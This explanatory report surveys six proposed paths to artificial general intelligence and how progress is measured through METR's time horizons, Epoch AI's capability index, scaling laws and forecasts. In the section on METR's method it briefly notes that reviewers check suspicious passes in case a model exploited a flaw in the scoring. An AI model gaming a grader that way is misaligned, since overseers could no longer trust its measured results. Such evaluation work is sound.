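# Six Paths from Current AI to Artificial General Intelligence: Linear, S-Curve, Hockey-Stick, Moonshot, Erratic and Perpetual Muddling

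## What the six paths claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. According to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a working target for many of the largest AI organisations within about a decade. People who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it often look at the same results but disagree about how progress runs from year to year.

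Six paths from current AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) come up often enough to have common labels: linear, S-curve, hockey-stick, moonshot, erratic and perpetual muddling. Each path is a model of how AI capability changes over time, with a stated cause for the shape of the curve. The labels do not come from a single theory, and writers use them loosely. All six paths also depend on what counts as AGI.

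### Where the finish line stands

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a question on a website that pools its users' forecasts, sets one of the lowest bars for AGI. In its early wording, a single system had to pass four tests. It had to pass a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human. It had to score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with pronouns that take some common sense to resolve. It had to reach at least the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. And it had to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play. The question describes these tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. The only real complication was that the system had to be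 "unified", able, for instance, to explain its own exam answers, so developers could not simply combine four specialist programs.

The question, opened by a user called Anthony, now has a less grand title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). A separate question on the same website covers a stricter "general AI system". At the end of October 2025, the pooled estimate was October 2027 for the weak version and June 2033 for the strict one. The estimates are more than five and a half years apart because the two questions define general AI differently.

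The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a far higher bar. It surveys AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert, answering in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. The gap between 2027 and 2050 is probably due in part to the definitions, since beating the top tenth of lawyers, accountants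 and engineers at their own jobs is much harder than passing an exam, but the forecasts also came from different people at different times.

The laboratories' definitions of AGI are looser. The 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without setting a percentile or cost limit or specifying which humans. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. A system could well be smarter than most people on paper and still be unable to hold down a job. The company had shifted its emphasis again by 2026, when heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* described a new statement of principles concerned less with a future AGI and more with the present.

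Other definitions of AGI are economic. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists two in its briefing *AGI*: $100 billion in profits, and world economic growth of 10% a year. METR itself uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI that does at least as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of these tasks, because current models are.

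This became a public dispute in September 2026. After OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Brockman did concede that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and not a single threshold, according to Mondaq's *Special Edition*. Huang had been more specific earlier. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he counts as AGI an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and puts the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By that standard, AGI can arrive while still being unable to do most professional work. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*,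 calls AGI a term from technical papers whose meaning has shifted, which seems fair.

### What a path model contains

A path model needs inputs, a rule that turns inputs into capability, and a threshold called AGI.

The most closely watched input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplying these gains gives 11.25, which they round down to ten, so "effective compute" (compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms) grows roughly tenfold a year. The uncertainty is large, as some estimates put the algorithmic gain at sixfold, which would double the product.

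To see how the inputs affect capability, researchers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and track the frontier models, the most capable at a given date. They also use broader measures, such as the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

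People disagree about the rule that relates effective compute to capability. On an invented scale, today's best model scores 50 and AGI scores 100. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and every tenfold increase adds ten points, capability rises in a straight line and reaches AGI in five years. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also rises tenfold a year and passes 100 in under four months. Genewein and colleagues regard both rules, and anything between them, as possible. If AI also speeds up its own development, growth could be faster than exponential for a while.

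Raising the threshold from 100 to 150 adds five years on the straight line but only about two months on the exponential. Arguments over the definition of AGI therefore matter much more to people who expect slow progress than to people who expect an explosion. This may be part of why each group finds the other's concerns odd.

### The six paths

On the linear path, capability rises by a roughly constant amount each year, because inputs multiply every year and each multiplication produces about the same gain.

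On the S-curve path, a new way of building or training models brings rapid gains, then smaller ones as it nears its limit. Progress speeds up again only when researchers find a replacement, so over decades it follows a series of S-curves.

On the hockey-stick path, progress is slow for a long time and then accelerates sharply. The acceleration comes from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the strongest form of this loop, the intelligence explosion, each improvement brings the next one sooner.

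Believers in the moonshot path think AGI needs an idea that more chips and data will not supply. Capability leaps when somebody finds it, so the curve is a gentle slope with a near-vertical step. METR notes that some people think a few more years of scaling will reach AGI, while others think it needs fundamentally new approaches. These views may be partly related to where people work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, suggested to Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them.

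On the erratic path, progress follows a jagged line, and its rate in one year is a poor guide to its rate in the next. The causes lie outside the laboratory, in investment booms and busts, shortages of chips or electricity, wars, regulation, and pauses after accidents. Metaculus users have listed several of these, including a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting to the power grid, and export controls on memory chips, as factors that could change when even weakly general AI arrives.

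In perpetual muddling, every model is better than the last, but some important human ability always stays out of reach, either because the gains keep shrinking or because the methods lack something that more compute cannot add. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for this view in R&D World, saying that people have told him for 25 years that the fix would take another year and a little more data.

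| Path | Cause | Shape | Warning time before AGI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Inputs multiply; each multiplication buys an equal gain | Straight line | Years, with a date that anyone can roughly calculate | A lasting bend, up or down, while inputs grow at the old rate |
| S-curve | Methods reach their ceilings and new ones replace them | Rounded staircase | Uneven; a plateau can end soon after a new method appears | One method that keeps improving for many years, or a plateau with no successor |
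| Hockey-stick | AI speeds up AI research | Long shallow rise, then a sharp bend | Short once the bend begins; AI's share of research work is the early sign | AI does more and more of the research and the pace stays the same |
| Moonshot | A new idea | Gentle slope with a sudden step | Almost none | Existing methods reach AGI by small improvements |
| Erratic | Money, politics, shortages, accidents | Jagged line | Hard to judge; the date slides both ways | Steady progress straight through a funding slump or a long pause |
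| Perpetual muddling | Shrinking gains, or a missing ability | Rises but stays below the threshold | Does not apply, since AGI never comes | A system that meets a demanding definition fixed in advance |

Some lists add a seventh path, the dead end, on which progress stops. In muddling, models keep improving. A method can also hit a dead end without the whole field doing so. If large language models stopped improving tomorrow and another method took over in five years, progress would look like a dead end until then and like an S-curve afterwards.

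### Two flaws in the list

The shapes can overlap. Suppose each method raises capability by 30 points over three years, and a successor takes off just as the old one fades. Each method's progress follows an S-curve, but the best available model improves by about ten points a year, which looks linear because ordinary noise in test scores could easily hide the wobbles. Something like this already happens on a smaller scale. According to Genewein and colleagues, the steady gain in algorithmic efficiency comes mostly from the accumulation of many incremental changes, with only a few breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A hockey stick can also turn into an S-curve, since self-reinforcing growth normally runs into some friction and slows.

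The labels name different kinds of things, so the paths can overlap. "Linear" is a shape, "moonshot" is a cause and "perpetual muddling" is an outcome. Someone could consistently expect an erratic decade and then a new idea that starts a feedback loop. Official scenario studies divide the possibilities differently.

The other flaw is that perpetual muddling is a path to AGI that does not arrive there. Nobody can attach a date to it, so a forecaster who allows for it has to give two answers: how likely AGI is at all, and when it comes if it comes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in this way. Treat the experts' median answers as if one person had given them, which is a simplification, and an 80% chance of AGI this century combined with even odds of 2050 or earlier makes a 40% chance by 2050. The year by which AGI is as likely as not then falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.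 A headline that reads "experts expect AGI in 2050" has quietly dropped the chance that they are waiting for nothing. (The other 20% is not all muddling, since AGI could also arrive after 2100.)

Whether a future counts as muddling also depends on how AGI is defined. If models pass every exam but still cannot manage a six-month project, AGI has arrived by the Metaculus "weak" standard, while progress is still muddling by METR's.

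### Capability and adoption

All six curves describe the capabilities of the best AI systems. Offices, hospitals and factories adopt those systems at a separate pace, which the curves don't show. METR says AGI's effect on jobs and wages depends on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as on how fast the technology advances. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI could be a "normal technology", an idea they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Its effects would then be profound, but no more so than the internet's, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

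Even if frontier models stopped improving, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to keep falling at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. AI adoption could therefore grow rapidly for a decade even on a muddling or stalled path, because far more people could afford work that only the richest laboratories can pay for now.

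The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to think along these lines. On average, they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will rank at least as a "technology of the century", the level at which the survey's scale of technological importance places electricity. The median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI, which the survey defines demandingly, will arrive by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.

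## How AI progress is measured, and why the measure changes the curve

Each of the six paths is a curve of capability over time. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have had to devise their own, and whether progress over the past few years looks steady or explosive depends largely on which one they use. Two of the most widely used measures are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They mostly cover the same models, but since late 2024 the best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line, while the longest time horizon has doubled every few months.

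### From human hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what a benchmark score meant outside the benchmark. A one-hour time horizon means that a model completes about half of the jobs that take a programmer an hour, which is more useful for a manager to know than that the model scored 60% on a coding test.

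The method starts with a set of tasks. Since January 2026 METR has used 228, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They consist of 66 very short software actions, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST and five AI research problems from another, RE-Bench. The shortest takes a human about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with a program that marks the answer.

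METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, who generally get the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. METR had no valid timings for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The contractors are also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

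Next, the model attempts each task about six to eight times. Each attempt passes or fails, and human reviewers check suspicious passes in case the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

METR then fits a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the length of the task. METR gives the formula as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. METR chooses the model's h and β to make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't count as twenty separate puzzles. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

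A hypothetical model with a horizon h of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has a two-in-three chance of completing a half-hour task and a one-in-three chance of completing a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be under four minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be an hour.

A 60-minute horizon refers to tasks that take people about 60 minutes, not to how long the model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

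### From GPT-4 to a working week

METR (2026) published these estimates in January, when it moved to the larger set of tasks. METR calculates the 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and attempts at random.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
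| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake slightly overstated the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

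Under the corrected method, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of almost exactly 12 hours, but this estimate is uncertain. It fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks that anyone can find online, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on the five public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. Allowing for errors in the human times would reduce the 12 hours by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this.

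METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to nine despite the better record, because occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and without them it can drop more steeply. Few of the long tasks were hard enough to constrain the curve.

METR's time-horizon measurements became less reliable as models improved. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its tasks. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and people had completed timed runs of only five of them.

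METR released a new version of its task suite on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

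The doubling time depends on where the calculation starts. In January METR put it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131. Changing the tasks made GPT-4 look weaker and GPT-5 look stronger, so the line between them became steeper.

### A single score from many exams

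Models saturate most benchmarks within a few years, so no single test can compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026. Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks using item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam, so these methods estimate the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together.

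The equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)).

The score is the model's result on one benchmark, as a share of the maximum. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α, which statisticians call discrimination, describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of nearly equal capability. When α is 1, a model one unit below D scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%. On a benchmark with a higher α, the same two models' scores would be further apart.

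Epoch AI observes only the scores, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all of them together. This works if some models took both an old benchmark and a new one. Their results show how much harder the new one is, so Epoch AI can place models that took only one of the two on the same scale.

Epoch AI chose the units for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum. It also has no true zero, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

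### One record on two axes

METR's formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log h, the logarithm of the horizon, in place of capability, C, and log t, the logarithm of the human time, in place of difficulty, D. Epoch AI estimates difficulty from how models perform, whereas METR assumes that it follows from how long people take. A logarithm turns repeated doubling into equal steps, so a series of models that rises steadily in C should have a horizon that doubles at regular intervals.

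The published numbers fit this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 150, while METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes. That is nearly six doublings, or about four index points per doubling. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At four points per doubling, the horizon should double about every three and a half months, which is close to METR's recent estimates.

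Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that the straight line and the exponential are essentially the same picture. He compared each model's time horizon with its raw score, the percentage of METR's tasks it completed. The logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the score, and the horizon doubles with about every 6 percentage points.

Six per cent of 228 tasks is about 14. Suppose a model completes half the tasks and has a one-hour horizon (an invented starting point), and each successor completes another 14.

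| Raw score | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 56% | 2 hours |
| 62% | 4 hours |
| 68% | 8 hours |
| 74% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 32 hours |

The first column plots as a straight line, while the second starts almost flat and then rises steeply. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) had already made the similar point that accuracy on the HCAST tasks alone is enough to predict the trend in horizons.

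Lewis thinks that treating the horizon itself as capability leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 has a corrected horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. By that measure, a minor update released within a few months would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He admits that the example is a little unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its estimate is very uncertain, but any exponential curve will eventually produce similar comparisons.

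Lewis attributes the exponential to how people's working time grows with difficulty. As a task gets harder, the time a person needs multiplies. A mathematics doctoral student might solve in an afternoon a problem that would take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, but he doubts that anyone would call the student dozens of times more capable. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions also find that the times vary multiplicatively. If he is right, a steady rise in ability will always look exponential when measured in human time, whether a person or a machine is improving.

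The obvious reply is that an hour of human work exists outside the test, and employers pay for it. Unlike points on the index, time has a true zero, and two hours is twice as long as one. METR's Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, describes the horizon as the amount of continuous human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. He says its main purpose is to show how fast this amount is growing and when it might reach a month of work, which he counts as 167 hours. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a month-long project is really many times harder than a one-day project. Lewis accepts part of this, allowing that doing tasks twice as long is a reasonable candidate for being twice as productive.

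The reply works only to the extent that the hours represent useful work, and they only partly do. Kwa himself says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that can be automated, since a model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways. METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to mark, unlike most jobs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that horizons on OpenAI's real internal tasks, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would suggest.

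Both sides can agree on the past, because changing the axis changes the shape of the curve but not the date on which a model first passed an eight-hour task half the time. The choice of axis matters when someone extends the curve to forecast progress. GPT-5 had a horizon of roughly three and a half hours, and Opus 4.6, six months later, had one of 12 hours. A straight line through those two points reaches 167 hours around 2035 if the axis is in hours, but in the spring of 2027 if each doubling takes up the same space on the axis.

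METR tested this choice against the record up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted far better than a straight line in hours. That seems a good reason to prefer the second ruler. The logistic formula does not guarantee an exponential fit because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the horizon estimates don't use the models' release dates. The formula counts each extra batch of tasks as a doubling of the horizon, but models might have taken four months or four years to manage the next batch.

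### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, called a spline, which could bend wherever the results required. Their simpler model is

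log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log t),

where α is now the AI model's ability (Epoch AI uses the same letter for something else), β is a slope that all the AI models share, and f is the flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line.

The curve relating how long a task takes a person to how difficult it is for an AI model was nearly straight for very short tasks and for long ones, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes three. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

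The new curves also predict better. Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to some families of tasks and tested them on others, where they were more accurate than an improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came on models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these models, the new horizon falls outside METR's published interval. The two methods give nearly the same answer for the strongest models.

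They then plotted each model's ability, α, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's own chart, and closer to it than their improved time horizons were. METR may therefore have been measuring something slightly different from what it intended. Its line tracks general ability on these tasks well, but is less accurate about human time in the range where the two diverge. This is mostly reassuring for anyone choosing between the six paths, because the flat stretch distorts the minutes on the axis much more than the shape of the trend.

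The evidence is less reassuring about the future, because difficulty may again rise unusually slowly or quickly with task length beyond 30 hours, where the older set of tasks stops. If month-long projects are hardly harder for an AI than week-long ones, the horizon could jump without much improvement in the models. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall even as the models keep improving.

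### Four trends through the same points

Even once the axis is chosen, the same data points can fit several curves. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, analysed METR's results with his own version of item response theory, in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. He then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which gives exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic curve and a power law, which both allow growth to speed up; and a curve that levels off at a ceiling.

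All four fitted about equally well. Moss calculated when each would reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. The AI Futures forecasters have used 125 years as the point at which AI could automate coding. Each range below has a 95% probability under Moss's model.

| Trend in ability | One month | Range | 125 years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
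| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | | Almost never | |

Going from one month to 125 years takes about ten and a half doublings. At Moss's estimate of 4.3 months per doubling, the straight line takes nearly four years to cover them, and the quadratic takes about two. The levelling-off curve fits the past as well as the others do, but it reaches its ceiling before either one month or 125 years. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. His estimate of that date barely moved from his starting assumption, which means that the results provided almost no information about it.

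A member of METR's staff replied that the records go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of these shapes would probably fit the earlier models badly. He expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period. Moss added the older models available in METR's two data sets and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although the early models put a visible kink in the trend. He also doubted that models that old should matter much for forecasting the next few years.

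METR doesn't use a levelling-off curve because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so until a slowdown shows, tiny differences in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. This is a fair objection to quoting a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling, and Moss's comparison suggests that METR's results can't rule one out.

Moss and METR's staff also disagreed about reliability. Moss had claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. He argued that METR considered tasks of average difficulty for their length, while users face a random mixture in which unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. The staff member answered that METR's curve already included the hard tasks, because it used every attempt at every task of a given length. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes.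 Moss's method gave about 110 minutes for an average task and five for a random one.

Moss withdrew his description of METR's method but still thought it measured neither of these things exactly. A statistician who works with METR then reported that his own similar model had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose lengths were only estimates. Moss's model treated errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. Three competent analyses of much the same results had disagreed by a factor of about 15, so the 80% figures are too unreliable to base conclusions on. The dates differ less, as Moss's two ways of counting put the one-month mark one to two years apart.

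### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Moss's kink also appears in Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also finds a 40% speed-up in METR's series in October 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

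Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more rigorously, using four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. A curve that fits past results well but predicts later ones badly does poorly on this test.

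Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures, while the fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

Lewis thinks much of this acceleration may come from the tests. Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. In Epoch AI's index, these newer benchmarks have about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones. Epoch AI's equation allows for differences in discrimination, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, stretched or shifted. Lewis doubts this assumption. If it is wrong, steady improvement in the models could appear to speed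 up when benchmarks with higher discrimination replace the older ones.

He sees a similar join in METR's tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly the tiny software actions and the rest are mostly from HCAST, and the trend turns upwards at about the point where models move from the first group to the second. A long task is roughly a chain of small steps, all of which have to work. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 98%, they are three points apart on single steps. On a chain of 20 steps, the first succeeds 36% of the time and the second 67%, a gap of 31 points. Models improving at a constant rate would therefore seem to improve faster when the test switched from single steps to chains.

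Both explanations fit the WeirdML results. Lewis would expect a straight line because WeirdML is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination and no join in the middle. Epoch AI's explanation is that developers haven't trained models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

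Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive, and the size of the acceleration is evidence against the tests explaining all of it. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 shortened by about a fifth, although most of the models behind the two trends were the same. That suggests the mix of tests can change the apparent speed, but a fifth is much less than Epoch AI's near-doubling on the index. The switch from steps to chains could have had a larger effect than METR's revision, which kept most of the old tasks, so the tests may still have produced a good part of the kink. Nguyen and Fithian's work doesn't resolve this, because their models give every task the same discrimination. Resolving it would require one varied set of tests, with the same mix of skills from the easiest to the hardest, and results for models from both before and after 2024.

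Either way, the kink is weak evidence that an explosion is approaching. If the tests caused it, progress has been steadier than it looks. If reasoning models caused it, a new method raised the pace once, and the index has since returned to a straight line. The hockey-stick path would require the line to keep bending. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a possible second bend, with Anthropic's own capability index rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. But METR, which reviewed the company's data, warns that this index also relies on tasks that are easy to check.

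Epoch AI gives the same warning about the acceleration of 2024. Its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers, and developers can use that marking to train models as well as to test them. Some of METR's November tasks needed judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of these tests useful.

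## The linear path: steady gains from multiplying inputs

Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line, while developers have multiplied their computing power every year. The two trends are consistent if capability depends on the logarithm of the inputs.

### Why multiplication gives a straight line

As a formula, the linear path is

K = a + b log₁₀(A × C).

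K is capability on a scale such as the index. C is training compute and A is a multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. The constant a sets the starting point, and b is the number of points each tenfold increase in effective compute adds. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the gains from chips and algorithms add together.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). If the index rises 14 points in that time, each order of magnitude corresponds to about 12 points.

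If compute growth fell to twofold a year, effective compute would gain 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, and the index would gain about nine points. Progress would slow by only a third, even though annual compute growth would drop from 400% to 100%, because the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute.

This rule is only a rough fit to results. The relationship that developers rely on when they plan training runs is about error. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for how its prediction error falls as training grows. The usual form is a power law,

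L = L∞ + kC^(−α),

where L is the average error and L∞ is the part that no model can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers choose k and α to fit the results of past training runs. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That implies an α of about 0.05, so ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the remaining error. At fivefold growth, a millionfold increase takes eight and a half years.

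A scaling law lets a developer train several small models and predict the error of a much larger one before paying for it. It doesn't predict what the larger model will be able to do. With 11% less error, the model might be able to find a bug in a large program, or it might only recall more facts. The law also describes training on text, whereas reasoning models get much of their ability from a separate stage of reinforcement learning. Ord calls the relationship "pretty bad", and in terms of cost it is. But a small fall in error can make a large difference to a task with many steps, so scaling could still make models much more useful.

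### The record since 2024

Epoch AI's list of record-holders includes these models:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's fitted trend is slightly lower, at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored about 167 in September 2026, which raises the rate since GPT-5 to about 16 points a year. A year's progress is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

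Progress is less steady over shorter periods. The record rose six points in the three months between o1-mini and o1, but less than one point in the seven weeks between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The most recent scores are also uncertain by about three points either way, equivalent to more than two months of progress, so a slow quarter is weak evidence that the trend has slowed.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the statistical model behind the index, points out that the model uses no information about time or compute. The model could have produced a trend of any shape, so the straight line is not a product of the method.

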